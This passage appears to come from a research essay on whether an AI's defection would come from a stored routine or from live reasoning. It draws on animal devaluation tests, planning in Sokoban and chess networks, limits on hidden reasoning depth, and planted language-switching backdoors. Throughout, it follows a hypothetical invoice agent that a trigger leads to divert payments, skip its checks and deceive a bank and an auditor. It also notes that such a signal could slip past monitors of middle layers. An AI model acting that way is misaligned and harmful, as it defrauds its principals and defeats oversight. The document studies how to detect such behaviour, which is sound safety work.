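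General ability doesn't easily replace this kind of practice. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that language models struggle at chess, and its authors knew of none that had reached competition level by reasoning in words, although far smaller networks play like grandmasters after dense practice. If a defection needed a specialised skill that the model's ordinary work never exercised, the model might do it badly whether it followed a stored routine or reasoned live.

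### Defections that could be compiled

Some defections need so little skill that a model could store them. The best candidates are short, always take the same form and succeed before anyone can respond. A coding agent might insert a known flaw when it sees a certain date, or an office assistant might send a password to a fixed address. The harm could still be severe if that single action gave someone else control of an important system.

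The invoice agent's payment is almost this simple. The agent makes payments every day, so it only needs to recognise the notice, skip its usual check and use a different account number. If the money left at once and nobody could recover it, the defection would be over before the auditor wrote. The bank's request for a second approval turns this short routine into a problem the agent has to solve.

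Stock replies might get the agent through a brief exchange with the auditor. Block describes Joseph Weizenbaum's program of about two hundred lines, which imitated a psychiatrist by responding to words such as "father" with prepared questions. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. But the program rarely fooled people for long if they set out to test it, and an auditor's job is to test what people say.

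### Would an unused routine survive?

Developers often continue training a model after it has acquired a behaviour. If the trigger never appears in this later training, the formula again gives the routine a weight of zero, so training puts no direct pressure on the model to keep or lose the routine. But the routine shares parameters with behaviour that is still changing, and updates that improve how the model handles invoices could damage the routine by chance. Training would not repair this damage, because it would not raise the training loss.

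Longer routines have more steps that later training can damage. If training had a 5% chance of damaging each step, independently of the others, a one-step routine would survive 95% of the time and a ten-step routine only about 60%. The model also has to keep recognising the trigger. Further training sometimes removes planted behaviour, as it did in some small sleeper agents.

The Go experiments suggest that an old skill can last either because the model still practises it or because what the model practises now is similar enough to serve the same purpose. In the nine rounds run by Tseng and colleagues, the program continued to beat attackers from earlier rounds, which they attribute to its training data still including games from those rounds. Each new attacker could also beat earlier versions of the program, even though the attackers' old games had dropped out of their own training data.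 They take this to mean that the newer strategy also worked against the older versions.

The agent practices the steps for making a payment on every honest invoice, but a secret routine for deceiving auditors would get no practice of its own. For the simplest version of the theft, the agent would have to retain only the response to the notice and the outside account number without practice.

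## How can a stored routine be told apart from live reasoning?

A stored routine and live reasoning could produce the same payment and the same polite reply to the auditor, so watching the invoice agent steal once would not reveal which one it used. Psychologists faced a similar problem with rats trained to press a lever for food. After training, they changed the value of the food and checked whether the rats pressed less.

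### The devaluation test

An animal performs a goal-directed action with its goal in memory, according to *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*. A habit is more automatic and does not need the goal in memory. With enough practice, a goal-directed action can become a habit.

Drummond and Niv contrast two older theories of learning. In Edward Tolman's theory, a rat learns that pressing the lever leads to food, so it should press less if it no longer wants the food or if the lever no longer delivers it. In Edward Thorndike's theory, the rat learns only to press when it sees the lever, so neither change should affect its pressing until it has experienced the new result.

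Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, tested what happens when a rat stops wanting the food:

1. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food. The rats also received another kind, which did not depend on pressing.
2. They gave one group an aversion to the food it had earned by pressing. A control group acquired an aversion to the free food instead.
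3. They returned the rats to the lever but delivered no food.
4. They let the rats earn food again, to check that the two aversions were equally strong.

In the test without food, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control group. Pressing produced nothing during the test, so they could not have learned then that it now led to something unpleasant. They must have combined two facts they had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is bad. The control group showed that having an aversion to some food was not enough to cause the drop.

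Withholding the food matters because an unpleasant result can also weaken a habit. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* describes rats that kept pressing at the usual rate after their food had lost its value. One group cut back only when pressing delivered the food again. Throughout, the rats with an aversion to the food visited the food tray less often. The same short sequence therefore contained a habit (pressing) and a step that depended on the food's value (visiting the tray).

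### How practice produces habits

The result of the test depends on how much practice the rats have had. Moderately trained rats press less once the food has lost its value, but extensively trained rats tend to keep pressing. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, explain this with a model in which two systems compete to control behaviour. One system stores a cached value for each action, a single number that summarises how much reward the action should eventually bring. The other uses tree search to predict an action's consequences step by step and evaluate them.

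Both systems estimate the same quantity. For an action *a* in a situation *s*, it is

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ<sub>*s′*</sub> *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) · max<sub>*a′*</sub> *Q*(*s′*, *a′*).

Here *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) is the probability that the action leads to a new situation *s′*, and the last term is the value of the best action available there. When the task ends, the value is what the final outcome is worth.

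Pressing the lever puts food in a tray, and the rat must go to the tray to eat it. If the food is worth 1 and both steps always work, pressing the lever and going to the tray are each worth 1. If illness then reduces the food's value to 0, tree search recalculates both values as 0. The cached value of pressing stays at 1, because it is stored without a record of which food it came from. It falls only after the rat presses again and experiences the result.

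In the model, the system that is less uncertain about an action's value controls that action. Tree search makes better use of limited experience, because a single observation can change its estimates for every earlier step. However, each search step adds some error, while looking up a stored value adds very little. With enough practice, the stored value of pressing the lever becomes the more reliable estimate, and pressing turns into a habit. Going to the tray is only one step from the food, so search keeps control of it. Search also keeps control when a rat learns two actions for two foods, since the rat then has less experience of each. Daw and colleagues reproduced these patterns in simulations, though they did not try to match the exact numbers from the rat experiments.

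If the invoice agent worked like this, a theft it had never practised would depend on search, because it would have no experience from which to store good values. Daw and colleagues note that a system can search a few steps ahead and use stored values for the rest. The agent might likewise plan the theft but carry out familiar steps, such as making the payment, by habit. The comparison with rats is loose, though, and it would not apply if an attacker had trained the agent to steal.

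### Devaluing the theft

Suppose the developers already know that the notice about the finance director triggers the payment. They could run a devaluation test by changing what the agent reads while leaving its weights alone. Before the notice arrives, one copy of the agent would read that a court had frozen the outside account, so nobody could use money sent there. Another copy would read that a court had frozen an unrelated account. If both copies made the payment equally often, the payment probably came from a stored routine. If only the first copy withheld the payment, it had probably considered what the payment was for.

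The precautions from the rat experiments apply here too. The bank should not return an error message during the test, because an error might also stop a stored routine. Afterwards, the developers should ask the agent whether the account is frozen, to check that it took in the news. Models are easier to test than animals in one respect. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* compared each mouse with itself on different days, after it had filled up on either the flavour it worked for or another one. Developers can instead start identical copies of a model from the same point and change a single sentence.

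They could also block the usual route while leaving the money as useful as before, for instance by making the bank's payment page refuse new accounts. An agent reasoning about how to get the money would look for another way to move it, or wait until the page worked again.

Neither test is conclusive on its own. A routine can contain a condition such as "pay unless the account is frozen", and an invoice agent may check every account as part of its ordinary work. That check could stop the payment even if the agent never reasoned about the purpose of the theft. The developers would need to try several changes that training is unlikely to have covered.

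An agent that pays anyway is also hard to interpret. Adams and Dickinson knew that their rats were pressing for food, but the developers may not know the agent's goal. If its goal were to damage the company rather than collect the money, a frozen account would give it no reason to stop. An agent that suspected a test might withhold the payment for that reason alone.

### Planning in networks trained only to react

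Stored routines are also hard to tell apart from live reasoning because training can store a procedure for planning as well as a fixed response. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. A careless push can make the puzzle impossible to finish. The agent has no built-in simulator for trying out moves. Its network takes in the board, runs three rounds of internal computation whose results carry over to the next move, and produces a move.

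Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses the result to influence how it acts. To look for such plans, they trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than similar ones that were given only the board, which suggests that the network had worked out the information itself. The predictions for all the squares tended to form connected routes from the boxes to the targets.

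The agent changed these routes as if it were evaluating them. In one puzzle, it first planned to push a box down a short corridor, which would have cut it off from another box. Over the next rounds of computation, it switched to a longer route that left the other box reachable. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps before it began, the 15 extra rounds of computation brought its plans closer to what it eventually did.

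The strongest evidence comes from experiments that changed the plans directly. The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short route. They then altered the network's activity so that it represented the squares on the short route as ones the agent would never use, and the start of the long route as part of its plan. They tried this separately in each of the network's three layers. When the routes were paths for the agent, it solved the level by the long route in 90–99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 28–34% after random changes of a similar size. When the routes were paths for a box, the figures were 56–81% for the targeted changes and 4–32% for the random ones. The plans therefore helped to cause the agent's moves.

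Bush and colleagues also give examples in which the agent forms a different plan after new walls block an obvious route partway through a level. They built these levels by hand to make the planning easy to see, so the examples are weaker evidence than the interventions. The researchers leave open whether ordinary agents learn to plan in more general environments.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly explains how another Sokoban network plans. The network's weights contain rules for how each move changes a position, which it uses to extend routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a route runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, allowing an alternative to form. The weights store the rules for building routes, but each route exists only in the network's temporary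 activity. If a theft were compiled, the weights would store the steps of the theft.

The evidence that the Leela chess network looks ahead came a year earlier, from a similar experiment. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* describes tests on puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. The researchers changed a small but important detail of each board and recorded the network's activity on the altered version. They then copied this activity, one square at a time, into the network's calculation for the original board. If a square held information that the network needed, the copying would lower the network's confidence in the right move.

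One important square was where the player's following move would land, after the opponent's reply. Copying the activity for that square reduced the network's confidence, on average, by the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 13%. The equivalent drop was only to about 37% for the most influential other square, excluding the altered square and the one where the immediate move landed. A probe could also identify the player's following move with 92% accuracy. Looking ahead was likely to help in these puzzles, so the results do not show that the network looks ahead before every move. Cruz found that the network's look-ahead varies greatly with the position, and that the network considers several lines of play.

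A network can look ahead and still fail to act on what it finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines puzzles in which Leela had the right move partway through its calculation but chose another. The signs of look-ahead were still there, but the network's late layers shifted its choice towards safer moves, and about 87% of these puzzles required a sacrifice. When the researchers weakened one of these biases towards safety, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

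The invoice agent might similarly work out that a frozen account makes the payment pointless, then pay anyway out of habit. A devaluation test would make it look as if the agent hadn't reasoned at all. Habit could also prevent the theft, for instance if the agent reasoned that it should make a false payment but reported the false invoice out of habit instead.

### Competence at many goals requires a world model

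The Sokoban and chess studies each examine a particular kind of network. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result about what an agent must have learned if it can achieve many different goals. Researchers use "world model" in several senses, including for systems that generate video (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026). Richens and colleagues use it to mean an approximation of the probabilities *T* in the formula above, which describe where each action is likely to lead.

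Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of situations, and the agent can get from any of them to any other. It always has at least two actions to choose from, and the probabilities do not change over time.
- The agent can observe its whole situation.
- The agent accepts goals as inputs. A goal can be a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences.
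- For each of these goals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. A smaller *δ* therefore means a more competent agent.

Under these assumptions, the agent's choices contain enough information to estimate every transition probability. If the true probability is *P*, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

Suppose a certain action works half the time and the agent's chance of success is always at least 90% of the best possible. If the agent can handle goals with 11 sub-goals, the error in its world model is at most about 0.24, and if it can handle goals with 101, the error is at most about 0.075. An agent that succeeds at longer goals must therefore have learned a more accurate world model.

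The proof works by giving the agent goals it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways. For instance, a questioner might ask the invoice agent either to get at least 60 immediate approvals in 100 attempts or to get fewer than 60. A competent agent will pursue whichever is more likely to succeed. By changing the number and noting where the agent's choice switches, the questioner can estimate how often the bank approves payments immediately.

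Richens and colleagues tested a version of this method on agents in an artificial environment with 20 situations and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) addresses such uneven competence by giving guarantees for individual transitions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that cannot observe everything. This assumption is more realistic for an agent that cannot see what an auditor is thinking.

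Short-sighted agents are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent's goals concern only what happens immediately after its next action, its choices need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities, even if it always acts perfectly. The need for a world model comes from goals that take several steps to achieve.

### From a world model to a theft

The theorem does not show how an agent uses its world model. A table that listed a good action for every situation and every goal would contain the same information without predicting anything at run time. Competence at many goals is therefore evidence of knowledge about the world, but it does not by itself distinguish live reasoning from stored responses.

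A world model is also different from a misaligned goal. In the theorem, the agent receives its goals from outside and uses the same knowledge to pursue all of them. If staff give the invoice agent many different tasks involving the bank, it has to learn how the bank responds. That knowledge would help it steal, but an honest agent would have it too.

The theorem also assumes that the agent is competent at a wide range of goals. But a triggered theft might have a single fixed goal, which a short stored routine could achieve without a world model. Stealing in many different circumstances, for different ends, would be better evidence that the agent had a world model.

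Richens and colleagues point out that even a competent agent may know little about rare events. Suppose the bank asks for a second approval on one payment in a hundred. For the agent that handles 101 sub-goals, the formula allows an error of about 0.015, which is larger than the 0.01 probability of a second approval. The agent could meet the theorem's standard of competence and still treat a second approval as impossible. It might then reason carefully about the theft and still fail when the bank asks for a second approval, just as a stored routine would.

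### Novelty, payoff and blocked means

The most informative observations come from changes that the developers make after training, without updating the weights:

| Change | What a stored routine would probably do | What live reasoning would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| **Novelty:** the auditor asks about an approval given last Tuesday | Give a stock answer or none | Give an answer that fits the question and the agent's earlier claims |
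| **Changed payoff:** a court freezes the outside account | Make the payment anyway | Hold back or choose a more useful target |
| **Blocked means:** the payment page stops working | Try again or stop | Look for another way to get the same result |

A suitable answer to a new question is the weakest of these signs of live reasoning, because a general rule may already cover the question. The evidence is stronger if an agent finds a new way to the same result when its usual route is blocked, and stops pursuing the result when it loses its value. A stored routine could do both only if it already contained the alternative routes and the conditions for stopping. If the agent did both across many changes that its training had not covered, live reasoning would be the simpler explanation.

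Failure is harder to interpret, because an agent can reason about a problem and still get it wrong, as KataGo and Leela did. If the agent handled the blocked payment better when given more time to compute, just as the Sokoban agent's plans improved with extra rounds of computation, it was probably reasoning. A routine that only looked up the next step would gain little from the extra time.

The developers should also test each step of the theft separately, since the rats' lever presses and visits to the food tray responded differently to the same change. The agent might make the payment out of habit, even when the account is frozen, but adapt its reply to the auditor to each new fact. In that case, it would need live reasoning only for the part where people respond to it.

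## How much can a model plan at the moment of defection?

Once the notice arrives, the invoice agent has to work out how to handle the bank and the auditor. A language model can do some of this work silently while it computes its next word. It can also write out its reasoning first, in a chain of thought (CoT). Written reasoning can support much longer plans than silent reasoning.

### Counting the steps between words

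Most language models use a design called the Transformer, which produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, information passes once through the network's layers, from lowest to highest, in what is called a forward pass. Results from the highest layers can reach the lowest ones only if the model writes a token, which it then processes when it produces the next one. So if a problem needs a long enough series of steps, each depending on the one before, the model has to write some of them down.

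Brown-Cohen and colleagues quantify this argument with opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation a system can perform between two points where people can read what it is doing. For an ordinary language model, they count the text going in and out as readable and everything in between as opaque.

To measure the chain, they treat the network as a circuit made of simple gates. Each gate performs one operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output, so gates that work side by side do not add to it. Many circuits can compute the same function *f*, and the depth of the function is that of the shallowest one:

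Depth(*f*) = min<sub>*C*</sub> max<sub>*P*</sub> length(*P*).

Here *C* ranges over circuits of reasonable size, which excludes giant tables of answers, and *P* ranges over the paths through each circuit.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and replaces a negative total with zero.

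1. In the first hidden layer, each unit has only one input. Multiplying it takes one step and replacing negative values takes another, which makes 2.
2. In the second hidden layer, each unit does its four multiplications at once, in one step. Adding four numbers in pairs takes two more, and replacing negative values takes one, which makes 4.
3. The output unit multiplies in one step and adds in two, which makes 3.

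The depth is therefore at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The gates add numbers in pairs, so a much wider network is only slightly deeper. For example, adding 1,024 numbers takes ten steps.

The same method gives a bound for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 27 billion parameters. When the model processes *T* tokens of text, its depth is at most 11,322 + 20 · log<sub>2</sub> *T* steps, so doubling the text adds only 20 steps to the bound. At the greatest length the model accepts, the bound is 11,662 steps.

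### Designs that allow longer hidden chains

Other designs can perform much longer chains of computation without writing anything. In the table below, *L* is the number of layers, *D* is how many numbers the network uses to represent each token internally, and *T* is again the number of tokens. *N* is the number of unwritten "thoughts" a model has before it answers. The formulas, from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, show how the bound grows and omit constant factors.

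| Design | Growth of the bound | What happens between tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in words | *L*(log *T* + log *D*) | Each new token ends the hidden chain |
| Recurrent network | (*L* + *T*) log *D* | Hidden information passes from one token to the next |
| Transformer with continuous latent thought | *LN*(log *T* + log *D*) | The network feeds its internal numbers back into its first layer |

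In a recurrent network, the chain can grow in proportion to the length of the text. With continuous latent thought, it grows with every thought. If Gemma 3 27B had 1,000 such thoughts before answering, its bound would rise from 11,662 to about 11.7 million. A model that could also store its internal numbers and reuse them in later sessions would have no fixed bound.

Redwood Research uses a variant of this measure to compare existing models. Among open models that reason in words, it finds none with a depth above 17,000, and it would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. It also reports that OpenAI's chief scientist said the depth of the company's current models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Redwood estimates that ordinary scaling would double the depth of standard models only every three to four years. A looped Transformer, which runs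 the same layers several times before each token, could double it immediately.

### Upper bounds and actual planning

The depth of 11,662 is the number of steps in a working circuit that Brown-Cohen and colleagues built for Gemma, not the number of moves Gemma could think ahead in a theft. They can't search every possible circuit, so a shallower one might exist. The count also depends on what a gate can do in one step. For Gemma 3 1B, a smaller model in the same family, they get 4,490, while Redwood Research gets 1,954 because its gates can do more.

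Many of the steps are also routine arithmetic. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Redwood Research counts 12,200 steps that only rescale groups of 16 numbers and could not contribute to a plan. Even if a network has enough depth for a certain kind of reasoning, it may never learn in training to use that depth for it. The bound therefore limits what a model could compute without writing, but it is weak evidence of how much of that the model can actually do.

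In experiments, models have managed only much shorter plans. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, 2026) tested models on finding a path through a network of connected points, where the experimenter can set how many steps the model has to plan. The models learned from final answers alone and had to plan within a single forward pass. Very small Transformers discovered strategies that needed up to three steps, and specially trained versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five. GPT-5.4 reached seven after seeing a few examples in its prompt. A model that had learned a strategy with up to five steps could use it for up to eight when tested, so discovering a strategy was harder than extending it.

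These numbers are close to the seven moves ahead that Cruz found in the Leela chess network. If each of the invoice agent's ten decisions required it to think through all the later ones, planning the whole theft would require looking further ahead than this. But path-finding puzzles are artificial, and a step in one need not match a step in dealing with a bank.

*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) looked for plans inside models while they reasoned in writing. Probes of Qwen3-32B could sometimes detect a rough version of the final answer early on, mostly in questions about knowledge or meaning, but found little early sign of it in tasks where each step builds on the last. The invoice agent might likewise identify the auditor as a problem at once, without having worked out a response.

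There is also a theoretical reason to expect a limit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a result that shallow circuits cannot solve the general problem of planning when actions have uncertain effects, as they do in the world-model theorem. The result assumes that certain widely held conjectures are true. A shallow network could still solve many particular cases, especially ones that resemble its training.

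### About three minutes without writing

Depth counts operations, which are hard to compare with the work in a theft. *Think Fast* (Gould, Ward and colleagues, 2026) instead measured tasks by how long they take humans. It tested 14 models on 43 benchmarks to estimate each model's no-CoT time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes in 50% of attempts without a written chain of thought. For GPT-5.5, the horizon was about three minutes.

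The horizon doubled roughly every 373 days, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days. At the central rate, it would grow from three minutes to an hour in about four and a half years. That growth would take about two years at the fast end of the interval and about eight at the slow end, so the trend is a poor guide to when unwritten reasoning might support hour-long plans. A design change could also break the trend.

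The three-minute figure could be too high or too low, partly because the human times are estimates. A model may simply remember a fact that a person would need several minutes to look up, which makes its reasoning seem stronger than it is. Redwood Research warns that models may not use their full ability when asked to answer without a chain of thought, which would make the figure too low. Researchers could train a model to do better, but then it would be unclear whether the training had revealed an existing ability or added a new one.

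Three minutes of thought could be enough for the invoice agent to decide whether to act on the notice. It might consider who now approves payments, how soon anyone would notice and whether the amount is likely to attract attention. But working out how to get the second approval, what the records will show and how to answer an auditor could take a capable person hours. Gould, Ward and colleagues interpret their results similarly, saying that a single decision may fit in unwritten reasoning but a plan lasting hours probably does not.

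Redwood Research expects many of the most worrying projects to need long chains of reasoning, because a model has to develop a strategy and keep revising it. One of its examples is setting up a copy of a model that runs inside a company but outside the company's control. It accepts that models could do some harmful things without long chains of reasoning. A fixed, one-step defection, like sending a password to a stored address, would need hardly any reasoning.

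### Hours with written reasoning

Models can complete far longer tasks when they write out their reasoning. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR times skilled people on software tasks and uses those times to estimate the length of task at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. The agent can use tools and take many steps.

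According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR put this horizon at about 12 hours for the best public models of early 2026, with a range of 5 to 61 hours. That is about 240 times as long as three minutes (range 100 to more than 1,200). METR has since added a newer model to its chart and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR (2026) had already noted that the suite contained relatively few tasks the latest models could not do.

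The two horizons come from different tasks and different models. METR has not published a horizon for GPT-5.5, and most of its tasks involve programming, machine learning or computer security. METR's agents can also run their code and correct it, so written reasoning probably doesn't explain their whole advantage. METR's tasks have clear instructions and success criteria. Agents do worse on messier work, and persuading an auditor is messier than fixing a program. The 12 hours are therefore not an estimate of how long a theft the invoice agent could carry out.

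*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of written reasoning. Models received a list of common words, each with a number attached. They were then given words from the list and had to look up each word's number and add it to a running total. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four of these steps in a single turn. With written reasoning, its counterpart DeepSeek-R1 could do more than 100, and GPT-5 could do more than 2,100. The task required no planning because the experimenters supplied every step, so written reasoning helped the models carry out a plan they already had.

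Horizons with written reasoning doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, and have grown faster since. The gap between horizons with and without written reasoning has therefore probably widened, but its size is uncertain because the trend without chain of thought has a wide interval. For an invoice agent built like today's models, a defection that needs hours of planning would almost certainly depend on text, either in a chain of thought or in notes, messages and files.

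### Acting one step at a time

An agent may not need a long plan. The invoice agent could make the payment, wait for the bank's request, answer it, and think about the auditor only when the auditor writes. Each decision might fit within three minutes even if the whole theft took a week.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks built mobile robots that worked this way. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes how they operated unsupervised in ordinary offices, and *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (Kirsh, 1991) sets out the theory behind them. A robot can look at the world whenever it needs information, so it does not have to keep a detailed internal model. If its job is to collect drinks cans, for example, a routine that moves its hand could take over when the robot has stopped and its camera shows a streak of red. The robot only responds to what it senses, using built-in priorities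 to select among responses, even though it appears to follow a plan.

Software can provide this sort of feedback too. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, proposed studying agents in operating systems and databases instead of the physical world. The invoice agent's inbox and payment records show what has already happened, so it does not have to remember everything or predict every reply. It can also reread its own emails, using today's message to the bank when it answers the auditor tomorrow, even if it never writes down a plan.

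METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could solve them in parallel. Debugging a complex program is a long task, since each fix reveals problems that make sense only in light of what the programmer has already tried. If the agent stole small sums through a hundred unrelated invoices, and nobody compared them, the theft might be a short task done a hundred times. A single large theft followed by an investigation is more like debugging.

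Kirsh explains that responding to the immediate situation is enough when the surroundings contain the cues needed to pick out actions that will not cause irreversible trouble later. A jigsaw puzzle meets this condition because the player can tell from the pieces on the table whether a new piece fits, and a correct piece never makes a later one harder to place. Kirsh thinks this condition often fails when a task involves other agents, dangers that a creature cannot yet sense, or problems that it has to solve before acting.

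The invoice theft has all of these features. Suppose the bank asks what the payment is for, and the agent replies that it is a refund to a supplier. That answer is sensible if the only aim is to satisfy the bank, but a week later the auditor asks for the supplier's original invoice, which does not exist. If the agent had considered the auditor first, it might have chosen a story that matched a real document, but now it cannot take back what it told the bank. With three minutes to think before each reply, the agent could look ahead a little, perhaps enough to avoid this mistake. Three minutes becomes less adequate as more people ask questions and their records overlap.

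The chance of a mistake also grows with the number of steps, as it would for a stored routine. If an agent had an even chance of getting each three-minute decision right, independently of the others, it would get ten in a row right only about once in a thousand attempts. To succeed more often, it would need easier steps. Metavert reports that METR's horizon for 80% success is roughly four to ten times shorter than its horizon for 50%. If the same ratio held without written reasoning, the agent could handle decisions of 18 to 45 seconds with 80% reliability, and would get ten in a row right about 11% of the time.

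Reliability matters even more in longer tasks. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, Sinha and colleagues show that the number of steps at which overall success falls to *s* is

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

An agent that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps in a row without an error, and one that gets 99.9% right has the same chance of completing about 693. Small improvements in unwritten reasoning could therefore make much longer step-by-step defections possible, even if the model still could not plan them in advance.

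This formula assumes that every step is equally reliable and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested what happens in practice by giving models one word per turn and having them report the running total without written reasoning. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had a more than 50% chance of having made a mistake by the fifteenth. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors of their own. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned in writing did not.

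The models in this experiment received no warning when a total was wrong. The invoice agent would often get one, since a bank rejects a badly filled-in form. Such feedback can help a lot. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), METR attributes the growth of its time horizons mainly to better reliability and recovery from errors. But feedback comes too late if the agent only discovers its mistake once an auditor has stopped believing it.

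A step-by-step agent also has to remember its aim. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, web agents succeeded 40–50% of the time on short versions of a task, but less than 10% when the same task came within a longer history. They failed mostly because they lost track of the objective or got stuck repeating themselves, although the information they needed was still available. The invoice agent could find it harder to remember its aim, because its instructions and most of its records concern honest work. If it never wrote down that it was trying to steal, it would have to infer that aim from the notice and its own past actions before each reply, or have the aim stored in its weights.

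## Does a trigger bring its own machinery or use what the model already has?

The invoice agent has to understand the bank's request and write a believable reply, however far ahead it plans. It might do this with the parts of its network that handle honest invoices, or with parts that do nothing until the notice arrives. Most of the evidence comes from models in which researchers planted a trigger and then examined the models' internals.

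### The heads that switch the language

Gaperon is a family of language models trained mostly on English and French, with versions of 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Its developers planted two triggers during pretraining, each made of three Latin words. One trigger makes the model continue an English passage in French, and the other makes it continue in German. Switching languages is harmless, so researchers can study the triggers without building a dangerous model.

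In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) asked whether these triggers work through the components that normally set the output language. They studied attention heads, which carry information from earlier words in a text to the word the model is processing. The 8-billion-parameter version has 1,024 of these heads.

To find the heads that matter, they used activation patching, the same kind of copying between runs that revealed look-ahead in the Leela chess network:

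1. They ran the model on English passages followed by the real trigger and recorded each head's average output.
2. They ran it on passages with a fake trigger, made of other Latin words of the same length.
3. They repeated the run with the fake trigger, but replaced one head's output with the average recorded in the first step. They then measured how much likelier the first word of the French continuation became.

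The effect of a head is the change in the logarithm of that word's probability:

Δ = log *p*(French word, with the head replaced) − log *p*(French word, without the replacement).

If the replacement raised the probability from 1% to 4%, for example, Δ would be log 4, or about 1.4. The ten heads with the largest effects are the trigger heads. Lasnier and colleagues used the same method without a trigger to find the ordinary language heads, comparing passages that began in French with passages that began in English. They did the same for German.

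They compared the two sets of heads with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of members two sets have in common by the number of different members they have altogether:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

The Jaccard index for two sets of ten heads that share *x* heads is *x* / (20 − *x*). It ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across the three models and two languages, so three to six of the ten trigger heads were also language heads. The expected index for two sets of ten picked at random is below 0.01.

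The language heads do not seem to be a by-product of planting the triggers. Many of the same heads were active for Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger in these models. The head that ranked highest in both sets produced similar output whether a trigger or ordinary French text had set the language. Still, four to seven of the ten trigger heads were not among the top ten language heads, and the index does not account for how strong each head's effect is.

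Lasnier and colleagues then switched off the shared heads to see whether the models needed them. For German, the models became worse at predicting the text, both after the trigger and after ordinary German. For French, switching off the heads made no significant difference in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models were trained on so much French that they have other ways of producing it. That is plausible, but the French result is still weaker than the German one, because the patching shows only that the shared heads can push a larger model towards French, not that the trigger depends on them.

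If a trigger works through heads that the model also uses for ordinary tasks, ordinary training maintains those heads, and only the link from the trigger to them has to survive training that doesn't use it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) cites this overlap as a possible reason why some planted behaviours have persisted through further training.

### From three Latin words to French

Lasnier and colleagues also traced where the models recognise the trigger. The signal that separates real triggers from fake ones forms between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers, and within the first four to seven layers in the largest model. Most of the layers come after that point and can use the signal.

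*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), by Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, examines what happens in between by following the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. In the early layers, many attention heads combine the pieces of the Latin words at the trigger's last position, and no single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The trigger depends heavily on the spelling of each word but less on the order of the words. Five of the six possible orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the complete reversal worked 70% of the time.

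The signal then passed through the middle layers. For much of this stretch, probes that Kulumba and colleagues had trained to tell French from English classified the triggered text as English. Yet disrupting the model's activity at the trigger's last position, at any layer, stopped the switch to French. In the last layer, a component that processes each position separately turned the signal into a preference for French words. This component accounted for about 63% of the effect, and it also handles ordinary French.

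The French trigger therefore seems to have its own pathway through the middle of the network and a shared one at the output. Kulumba and colleagues describe the hidden signal as at right angles to the direction that normally marks a text as French. But they also found that this direction is poorly defined in many of the layers concerned, so the right angle is less certain than the probes' failure to detect the signal.

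If the invoice agent worked in a similar way, a new part would recognise the notice and carry its effect forward, and an old part would write the emails. A monitor that checks the middle layers for signs of theft might find none, even though the signal that leads to the theft is already there.

### Detecting the trigger and controlling the switch

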